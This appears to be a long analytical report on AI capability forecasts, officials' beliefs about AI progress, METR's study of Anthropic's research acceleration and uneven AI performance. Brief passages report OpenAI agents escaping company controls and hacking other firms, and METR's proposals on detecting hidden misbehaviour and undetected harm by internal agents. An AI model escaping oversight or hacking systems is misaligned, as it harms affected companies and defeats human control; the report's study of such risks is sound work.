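The AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades public predictions, lists all three as misses in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September it had settled five of the 11 forecasts it tracked. The only one of the five that had come true was the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet on the olympiad gold medal. The fourth miss was the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. He also said then that people should stop training radiologists. The number of US radiologists rose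 by 17% between 2014 and 2023.

One correct prediction out of five is a poor record, but five is a small sample, and the ledger covers only the most prominent predictions. Some of the grades also depend on interpretation. For example, people can disagree about when an AI agent has "joined the workforce".

It is too early to judge the boldest predictions. In January 2025, Amodei said that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. That May, he said it could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Altman expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. In August 2025, Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away.

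Todd's description of the leaders as only slightly too fast is therefore premature. Under his rule, a prediction can take up to three times as long as its author said, so Musk's claim about the end of 2025 would have until December 2027 to come true. The rule may be useful for planning, but under it, nearly all the leaders' misses so far would not count as misses.

### Revisions in 2026

Some of the most careful forecasters changed their minds within weeks. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. The longest measured so far was about five hours. Opus 4.6 raised that to 12 hours in February, and on March 5 she wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours, if the horizon could still be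 measured.

METR's 40-hour estimate for GPT-6 Astra is at the very top of her January range and well below her March guess. At a doubling every 3.6 months, growing from 40 to 100 hours would take almost five months. Unless the newest models are much better than Astra, she guessed too low in January and then overcorrected in March. But estimates for the strongest models are too uncertain to confirm either error.

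The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved even more. In August, Lifland's median date was January 2030 for AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather do without its human software engineers than without the AI. Less than three months later, he and his colleagues all thought AI would probably reach a more demanding milestone in 2027, becoming so good at research that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than lose it. In their own model, the chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's report had been less than 4%, even with the most aggressive settings.

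LEAP's dates for broad automation are decades later. In its survey of April and May 2026, the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, according to results the Forecasting Research Institute published in June. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much as the human labour.

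Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't, the typical expert's forecast implies a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The question also counts AGI as having arrived only when more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that it exists, so some of the delay could be the time they take to recognize it. That can hardly explain a delay of decades. By contrast, the AI Futures Project now gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

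In 2022, ESPAI's combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, the date was 13 years earlier, 2047. The same researchers gave 2116 as the date when machines could fully automate every occupation. LEAP's definition of AGI is narrower than ESPAI's "every task" because it leaves out physical work, yet LEAP's experts gave a slightly later date in 2026 than ESPAI's researchers had in 2023. The near-term surprises in between have not obviously led experts as a whole to expect broad automation sooner, though the two surveys ask different people differently worded questions.

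### Whether early results favour fast forecasts

A forecast that underestimates progress can be proved wrong before its target date. The experts' median forecast for FrontierMath in 2030 was 75%, but AI scored 94% in September 2026. Because a record score can't fall, the forecast was already too low. A median of 99% could not have been shown to be too high until the end of 2030.

Scoring forecasts early can therefore make a group seem to underestimate the speed of progress, even when its errors are balanced. Suppose ten people each predict that a different milestone will arrive in 2030, but five arrive in 2026 and five in 2034. Someone who checks at the end of 2026 will find five predicted dates that were too late and none that were too early.

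Several of Todd's strongest examples have this problem, including the FrontierMath forecast for 2030 and ESPAI's date of 2054. LEAP's experts may still turn out to have overestimated progress on other questions for 2030. For example, they expected self-driving vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by then, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If a bold claim with a one-year deadline is wrong, as Musk's was, that is clear within a year, while a claim that AI won't do something before 2040 can't be fully confirmed until 2040. Lists of failed predictions therefore come to include many short-deadline predictions by company leaders.

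The fairest way to judge the forecasts is to count every question whose date has passed, whatever the outcome. Forecasts on those questions were mostly too low, but by less than Todd's most striking examples suggest. For the end of 2025, the LEAP experts' median forecasts were too low for both FrontierMath and AI-assisted work, though both outcomes were within the range that the typical expert thought likely. The AI Digest's respondents were nearly exact on two of their five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The errors for 2026 look larger, and they are unlikely to shrink with less than a month left.

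These results don't show whether broad automation will arrive closer to 2028 or to 2050. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks, including risks from AI.

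## What lawmakers and officials believe, and where they get their picture

There is little direct evidence of how fast lawmakers think AI is improving. Few lawmakers answer surveys, and pollsters mostly ask about AI's effects on society or who should regulate it. Surveys of policy researchers ask about the pace in more detail, but the researchers only advise legislators. Ministers and senior advisers talk about the pace in public, but what they tell an audience may differ from what they believe.

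US national security officials surveyed in 2026 expected human-level AI much sooner than LEAP's experts did, although many of them thought their colleagues were underestimating the pace of AI progress. So the evidence doesn't show that officials in general expect slower progress than experts.

### Legislators and their staff

Some of the largest surveys of elected officials are several years old. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The share who thought governments should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and the share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. The researchers can't rule out other causes, but the change suggests that one well-publicised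 product can shift officials' views considerably. About half (52%) felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

State legislators are harder to reach. When Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 of them in December 2021 for *How New Issues Become Polarized*, 129 offices answered, or about 2%. Forty members of Ohio's legislature answered an anonymous poll in March 2026, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). Most used AI in their work, and only 10% saw it mainly as a threat to jobs. Among Democrats, 73% wanted federal regulation, compared with 28% of Republicans. These percentages fit a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so one Democrat's answer would shift the Democratic figure by about seven points.

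In a survey reported in HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, 57% of the congressional aides who responded wanted a mix of federal and state AI rules. HillFaith gives no sample size, and aides' preferences about who should regulate AI don't show how fast they think it is improving.

YouGov surveyed a representative sample of more than 100 British members of Parliament (MPs) in May 2023, as Thom Carter reports in *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*. Appraise, the network of AI policy professionals that commissioned the poll, reports in *MP survey 2023* (2023) that 44% of MPs were optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. The survey took place more than a year before the first reasoning models were released.

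In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 125 British lawmakers had backed a campaign by the group ControlAI for the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. These lawmakers chose to back the campaign, so their support doesn't show what Parliament as a whole believes. A lawmaker could also back it while thinking that superintelligence is decades away.

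### National security officials

The most detailed survey of officials comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 national security practitioners, collected between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, typically for ten years. The respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals. Only 17% of those with government experience had served in Congress or on its staff, so the results mainly concern the executive branch.

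The median respondent expected "AGI-like" systems in 2032, and 80% expected them by 2035. LEAP's experts, surveyed at about the same time, gave a median date of 2050. Different definitions probably explain part of this 18-year gap. The officials forecast AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, with no test for deciding when it had arrived. LEAP's definition is stricter, with set thresholds for performance and cost.

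Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their respondents' dates are close to those of professional forecasters. They compare the dates with the AI Futures Project's model and a Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI, which is an easier milestone than the one their respondents were asked about. A comparison with LEAP's forecasts would have suggested that respondents and forecasters are far apart.

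The 2032 date is better evidence about officials who work on AI than about the government as a whole, because officials who think AI is unimportant were less likely to take part. The researchers sent 350 invitations through their professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. About 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, funded the project.

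The researchers also asked respondents to name the most significant gap in the national security community's understanding of AI. The most common complaint was that the community underestimated the pace of AI progress. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. However, the researchers worded the question as if a gap existed, and the answers are second-hand accounts of colleagues' beliefs. Some respondents made the opposite complaint, that leaders overestimate what AI can do now and underestimate how hard it is to build into military equipment. Both complaints can be true, because the first is mostly about the rate of progress and the second about current capabilities.

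The survey was limited, but it covered a group that had been "very difficult to reach" in the past, according to survey co-author Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). It closed just before news emerged that an OpenAI agent had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Several respondents had already said that their expected dates had moved closer in recent months, so the same people might give different answers now.

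### The researchers who advise them

Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the professional groups on LEAP's expert panel, so the panel's policy researchers apparently expected about as much progress as the other experts did.

If so, they also shared the panel's errors, such as its low forecasts for the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro. But individual panelists could have given a legislator very different advice. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a quarter of the superforecasters expected a top score of at least 60% on those problems by 2030, while the median expert expected 33%. A lawmaker's view of AI progress may therefore depend more on the individual adviser than on the adviser's profession.

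Foreign policy specialists are also divided. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 of them about the state of AI in 2035, and according to Brandt and Segal, they agreed on almost nothing except that nobody was prepared to govern the capabilities that might be coming.

### What officials have said about the pace

On August 9, 2025, David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025); full post in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025)). Sacks argued that these narratives depended on a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself and leave its rivals behind. He said that the leading models instead had similar scores and companies kept overtaking one another. He also described strong improvements in quality and price, and wrote, "None of this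 is to gainsay the progress."

The scores at the time support his point about competition. The best models that OpenAI and Google had released in the spring were only about two ECI points apart, within the margin of error. But close scores don't show how fast the companies are improving. GPT-5, released the same week, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, more than double that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February. Epoch AI later found that the best ECI score had risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as before.

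It was also too early to rule out a take-off. In *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research in 2027, two years after the post. Similar scores also turned out to be compatible with AI speeding up its own development. In autumn 2026, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were again about two ECI points apart, yet METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

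Sacks came to the White House from technology investing. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* that Sacks's firm moved to divest its stakes in Meta and xAI when he took the post.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, expected much faster progress. In February 2025 she attributed this expectation to others, saying "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time" (von der Leyen (2025), in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). By May 20 she had adopted it herself. In a speech published by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, she said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we" thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year".

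The measurements available that May could not confirm von der Leyen's date, because no benchmark defines "human reasoning". Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, and METR's published doubling time was seven months. On that trend, the best horizon would have reached about nine hours by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours, so she was right to expect rapid progress. Whether AI now approaches human reasoning depends on the task. It has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but METR's researchers still found its designs for new evaluations useless.

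She also had a reason to emphasise speed. She was arguing for a more flexible EU budget, and a technology that had made a seven-year plan obsolete was a good example of why it was needed.

British ministers have been more guarded. In a written parliamentary answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Lloyd of Effra (2025) said on December 17 that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI but that ministers must take the possibility seriously. Another minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), used nearly the same words on January 21 in an answer with the same title. The wording presumably came from their department, so it reveals little about what either of them believes. METR published its much shorter doubling times that January, but an official could have given this answer whether they expected AGI in 2027 or in 2050.

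### Where the information comes from

Lawmakers and officials learn about AI from several sources that differ in how current they are, what they can reveal about unreleased models, and whose interests they serve.

| Source | Delay | Access to unreleased models | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company briefings | Very short | Full, but the company decides what to reveal | Investment, contracts and favourable rules |
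| Hearings | Usually weeks | Mainly through company witnesses | Depend on the witness |
| Government testing institutes | Weeks or months | Some, if companies agree | No product to sell, but a need for companies' cooperation |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Months to a year | Little, since it draws mainly on published research | No product to sell, but many contributors to satisfy |
| Officials' own use of chatbots | Months behind the companies' best models | None | Companies want customers |

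Company staff know the most about unreleased models, and outsiders can seldom check their claims. Respondents to the national security survey worried that the government depends on industry for expertise, which lets companies shape policy. Cybersecurity Dive listed the government's inability to verify AI companies' claims among the survey's key findings.

Lawmakers can use hearings to question people with different views, but only if they invite them. The heads of OpenAI, the chipmaker AMD and the computing company CoreWeave attended a Senate hearing in May 2025, along with Microsoft's president. All four companies profit from wider use of AI. In January 2026, a British parliamentary group heard from Yann LeCun, a prominent researcher who doubts that language models alone will lead to human-level AI (CMS, *Yan LeCun in conversation with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence*,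 2026). Lawmakers at the Senate hearing could have come away with very different expectations from those who heard LeCun.

Lawmakers often ask about how people use AI rather than how fast it is improving. At a congressional roundtable in April 2026, members raised sensitive government data, pornographic images of real people, and military AI that might refuse to take lethal action, according to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026).

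Government institutes can test companies' claims. The UK AI Security Institute exists partly to gather evidence for ministers, and companies have let it test some models before release. The United States has a counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Even so, respondents to the national security survey said the US government lacked the capacity to independently test AI systems before relying on them for critical military functions.

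The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises research for governments. Its planning phase ran from February to July 2025, and it came out in February 2026. That same month, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the longest measured time horizon from about five hours to 12, too late for the report to include. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute also serve in the report's secretariat, so ministers who hear the same message from both are not getting it from fully independent sources.

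Shorter guides can be more current but still mislead about dates. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers written soon after Opus 4.6 came out, projected that AI would complete week-long tasks in 2028 if the trend continued. Fox also noted that the doubling time since 2024 had been about 3.5 months. At that pace, AI would go from 12-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks, a working week, in about August 2026. METR published its 40-hour estimate for GPT-6 Astra in November.

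Officials also have growing experience of using AI themselves. In a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff by the research firm Penta Group, six in ten said they used AI at least daily, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026). Daily use was more common among Republicans (69%) than Democrats (57%). The share who said AI informed their view of a topic rose from 17% in 2025 to 27%. Croce and Siddiki's *What Municipalities Really Want* surveyed 52 municipal leaders in New York State and found that many of their governments already used consumer AI tools.

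What people learn about AI from using a chatbot depends on what they ask it to do. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) describes aides using chatbots to find reporters' contact details, draft amendments and suggest hearing witnesses. Aides can learn from this whether a chatbot is useful for office tasks, but they learn little about what AI can do in mathematics or cybersecurity. Senator Tommy Tuberville compared talking to ChatGPT with talking to an expert, while Senator Brian Schatz told NOTUS that AI is "wrong more often" than people.

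Officials can also mistake restrictions on an AI tool for limits of its ability. The House of Representatives bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot, and about half are in use. Copilot refuses to write criticism of politicians or parties, so an aide who asks for it can't judge from the refusal how well Copilot can write.

Legislators may not share their staff's experience with AI. The press secretary to Representative Cleo Fields says AI saves her three or four hours a week, but Fields doesn't use it.

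## Capabilities that most people never see

Most people have little chance of finding out what the best AI models can do. A congressional aide, for example, may know AI only from a restricted office chatbot. Companies keep their newest models to themselves for a while, and few users choose the strongest model available to them. Non-specialists can't judge advances in fields such as mathematics, and many everyday requests are so easy that last year's models could already handle them.

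Limited exposure to AI's capabilities explains fairly well why people fail to notice AI improving, but it explains less well why they disagree about what AI can do today. Anthropic's staff see the company's newest models first, yet they gave much the same answers about today's AI as the US public.

### Models that companies hold back

According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), Anthropic had discovered by March 2026 that its Mythos model could hack as well as a national government's specialists. In April the company announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations, but not the public, access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could fix weaknesses in their software before attackers found them.

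The preview's 80% time horizon was about twice the previous best. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the model was nearly four months ahead of anything METR had measured before.

Specialists who read technical reports were probably not much further behind than that. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* assessed the best internal models of four companies and found none significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of May 19. But some documented models, such as Mythos Preview, aren't available to the public. METR also relied on the companies' word that they had shared their best models, and any company could have left the exercise without the public finding out.

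The public can also be late to learn what internal models do. Yudkowsky and his co-authors, who warn that superhuman AI would kill everyone, write that OpenAI's agents began escaping its controls in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI first described the events publicly at the end of July, and a METR investigation in August showed that they were much worse than OpenAI's account implied.

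### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On November 5, METR published the most detailed outside study of progress inside an AI company. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, invited METR to do the study.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks assessing Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), they saw scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to try the models.

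Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would also not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

Part of the evidence was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR compared how fast scores on it had risen before and after October 2025:

| Analysis | New pace as a multiple of the old |
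|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval of the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

By the main estimate, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress, at its old pace, in one year. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The choice of method matters at least as much, since an estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Brinsa reports that most alternatives fit the data about equally well.

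METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The unreleased models mainly affected how METR's readers could interpret the trend. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) that readers who saw only public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate only from about 1.7 to 1.9, but it made a lasting acceleration more plausible than a single jump. The difference matters for forecasts because next year's progress would return to the old pace after a single jump.

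### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to disclose where this had happened, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Mowshowitz, the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. Readers therefore can't check one of the main reasons for expecting the acceleration to continue or stop.

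Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

In August, Brinsa writes, Anthropic stated in a public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. In a confidential version, which METR read, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. The public wording was consistent with that number, but even a careful reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3.

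METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Why specialists were surprised

Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's findings imply a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Their model had given such a result a very low probability. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

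Mowshowitz thinks they had no excuse. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier, in the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5, and people at the companies had been saying publicly that progress was very fast.

But outsiders could not check such statements, and an AI company has commercial reasons to make them. The reaction to METR's findings suggests that the lack of a trusted source mattered as much to specialists as the lack of numbers. Lifland and colleagues called METR's report the biggest single influence on their new forecasts, even though METR could publish so little of its evidence.

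People who work at AI companies don't have a complete view either. They usually can't see other companies' unreleased models, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

### Which models people use

In August 2025, three days after OpenAI released GPT-5, Sam Altman posted on X the share of ChatGPT users who used a reasoning model on a given day. It had risen from less than 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which cost $20 a month. Part of the rise probably came from GPT-5 automatically sending some questions to a reasoning model.

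Before GPT-5, more than 99% of free users did not use a reasoning model on a typical day, although the first one had appeared almost a year earlier. At the rates of progress Epoch AI found with and without reasoning models, the difference over those eleven months is about 7 ECI points, or half a year of progress at the faster rate. Someone who used ChatGPT every day could have missed about half of the improvement that led specialists to revise their views.

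Those figures are more than a year old, and reasoning has become more common since. In its 2026 Economic Index, a study of how people use Claude, Anthropic found that users had turned on extended thinking (its name for longer reasoning) in about a third of work conversations. But programmers were still the main users of the strongest models. Opus, the most capable model family in the data, was used in 54% of sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but in only 10% of conversations in its chat and office products.

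Anthropic doesn't separate free users from paying ones in those figures, and some people may also have chosen a smaller model because it answers faster. Whatever the reason, a programmer and an office worker who both say they use Claude every day have often based their opinions on different models.

Companies can also use far more computing power on a task than a subscriber can. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, put the difference at "like 10,000x". The figure is loose, but even a small difference would let staff get results from a public model that subscribers can't get.

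### Advances that only specialists can judge

To notice that a model has improved at mathematics, a user has to ask it something hard and recognise whether the answer is right. Suppose last year's model proves 20% of the theorems in an advanced textbook, this year's proves 80%, and both write equally confident prose when they fail. A mathematician will see an enormous improvement, but a reader who can't follow the proofs will see both models produce something that looks like a proof every time.

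A newer model that reports its failures more honestly may even look worse than an older one. If the newer model reports failure on one theorem in five, while the older one presents an invalid proof as correct whenever it has no valid one, only the newer model appears to fail.

Such a reader has to rely on someone else's judgement. This was unusually easy with the Riemann hypothesis because the problem is famous and a computer could verify the proof. Most results in research mathematics have neither advantage, and few reach the news.

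In computer security, people who find a weakness in widely used software normally keep it secret until the maker has fixed it, since publishing it would help attackers. The better a model is at finding serious weaknesses, the more of its results have to stay secret for a time. The public is therefore likely to learn of the ability from an attack or from a company's announcement, which is easy to dismiss as marketing.

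### Requests that an older model already met

Most people don't ask for proofs or security research. In Anthropic's data, Claude conversations most often produce explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). In personal conversations, explanations and recommendations together make up almost half of the results.

Consider a user whose requests last year's model met 95% of the time. This year's model can improve on that by at most five percentage points, however much better it is at hard tasks. The numbers here are invented:

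| User | Last year's model | This year's model | Visible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for recipes, emails and explanations | 95% | 99% | 4 points |
| Asks for help with unsolved research problems | 10% | 60% | 50 points |

Both users can describe their experience accurately and still disagree completely about how fast AI is improving.

Even the four-point gain is hard to notice. If the old model succeeds on 95% of requests, more than a third of users will see no failures in 20 requests, so they have no failures to compare with the new model's. A user would have to record the results of about 280 requests to each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test.

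A rise in a model's success rate from 95% to 99% makes failures five times rarer, which matters to someone who sends its answers to customers without checking them. People can also discover new capabilities by asking harder questions, but someone who stopped giving a chatbot difficult work after it failed in 2024 won't find out that it now succeeds.

Anthropic's data show what people ask for but not how many of those requests an older model would have fulfilled, so the size of this effect is unknown.

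### Whether more use goes with higher estimates

If people underrate AI because they see too little of it, those who see more should rate it higher. Anthropic tested part of this by linking about 9,700 survey answers to the same people's use of Claude. People who more often handed over whole tasks, or who used Claude more for work or for programming, said that AI could do a larger share of their work.

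This is what the explanation predicts, but causation could run the other way, since people who already think AI is capable are more willing to delegate to it. Experience in an occupation also matters. People with at least 15 years in their occupation put the share of their work that AI could do about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year did. Many said that AI lacks the judgement and knowledge of context that their work requires.

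Anthropic also asked what share of respondents' work AI would be able to do in 12 months. These groups all expected about the same increase, so the gaps between them remained. Software engineers expected about as much progress in their work as construction managers did in theirs. Heavier users therefore gave higher estimates of what AI can do, now and in a year, but did not expect faster progress.

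The comparison between Anthropic's staff and the public showed the opposite pattern, as the two groups agreed about the present but disagreed about 2030. Heavy use alone can't explain this. A better explanation may be that staff formed their expectations by watching several generations of models arrive, including unreleased ones. Hiring could also explain it, because Anthropic attracts people who already expect rapid progress.

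Sacher and colleagues think the public and staff have had different experiences of what AI can do. According to the Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, they used an economic model to convert each person's answers into a growth rate for the US economy in 2030. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff, and beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the difference.

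### Whether insiders overrate their own tools

Insiders are also most likely to be wrong in those beliefs about time. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and objected to its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

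People can feel much faster without producing much more of value. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) explains that users may take on extra tasks because AI does them quickly, even though the tasks weren't worth doing before. Someone who makes 20 charts in the time one used to take is 20 times faster at making charts, but may have needed only one.

The figure of 12 is still compatible with METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving only twice as fast. Suppose AI makes half of the steps in a research project 12 times faster, while the other half, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before. The project then takes 54% of the original time, a speed-up of 1.85. Even if the faster half took no time, the speed-up would be only 2. Thomas Kwa of METR similarly argues that if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, faster programming can raise output only up to a fixed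 limit, though some of his colleagues reject his assumptions.

So staff may be right about the part of the job they have in mind, but wrong if they treat it as a measure of the company's progress. Outside studies can err in the other direction. In METR's later trial, 30% to 50% of developers withheld some tasks, and the trial is probably also missing the people who rely on AI most (METR, 2026).

### Disclosure as a remedy

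Publishing more about internal models would mainly help specialists, and through them journalists and officials. It would do little for people whose everyday requests an older model could already handle.

OpenAI has begun publishing data on how its own researchers use AI agents, including how often the agents succeed. These figures are more informative than a general statement that AI is speeding up research. But the company chooses what to measure and when to publish, and outsiders can't rerun the analysis.

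Embedded evaluators are meant to let outsiders see capabilities that the public doesn't. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is for evaluators to understand the company's systems as well as the company does. It says the public won't understand them as well because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

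Under such an arrangement, the public gets a more trustworthy verdict but not necessarily the evidence behind it. Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside scientists should also be able to read the evidence and reach their own conclusions. She adds that publishing the evidence lets people judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to pick a lenient one.

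METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers and METR produce and publish such evidence together. The proposal covers whether training may hide signs of worse misbehaviour, whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the growth of AI capabilities. The last of these is the most relevant to beliefs about the pace of AI progress.

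An earlier trial shows how much this approach depends on the companies' cooperation. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluators acknowledge that they contested relatively few redactions, left out some unflattering claims they couldn't firmly defend, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. They ask for clearer standards on what companies must disclose.

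The most radical proposal is the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, which calls for "total research transparency". *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) explains that nearly anything one AI researcher can see, including training code, would be open to everyone. The plan combines this with an agreement between the United States and China to regulate AI development jointly. Without such an agreement, this much openness could speed up companies that are behind, the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions.

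That reason is stronger for training methods, which could clearly help a competitor, than for a model's benchmark score or the date when most employees could first use it. Those two facts reveal much less, and METR used them to place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. If every leading company published them, outsiders could follow the pace of internal progress without learning how the companies achieved it.

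## Uneven performance and what people infer from it

Two people can use the same AI model and disagree about how capable it is because they gave it different tasks. Such disagreements are common because AI performance is jagged, meaning that models do very well on some tasks but fail at others that people find easier. Current models help prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, yet METR's researchers found no use for the AI evaluations that models designed.

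People tend to assume that someone who is good at one thing will be good at related things. This assumption works fairly well for judging other people, but when applied to AI it leads some observers to underrate a model and others to overrate it.

### The consultants' experiment

The idea of a "jagged technological frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment with the Boston Consulting Group. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of a working paper released in September 2023. The frontier separates tasks on which AI helps people from tasks on which it makes their work worse. It is jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a professional can lie on opposite sides.

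The experiment split 758 consultants into three groups: one worked without AI, one could use GPT-4, and one had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write instructions for it. About half of the consultants did 18 tasks on inventing and launching a new shoe, which earlier trials had shown to suit GPT-4. The rest had to advise a company on which of its brands could grow most. Their spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when it was simply given all the material.

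| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of shoe work (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Correct choice of brand | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Coherence of advice on the brand (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Consultants with AI were also about 25% faster on the shoe tasks, but they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the brand problem right. Training seems to have made this worse, although the difference between the trained and untrained AI groups could be due to chance.

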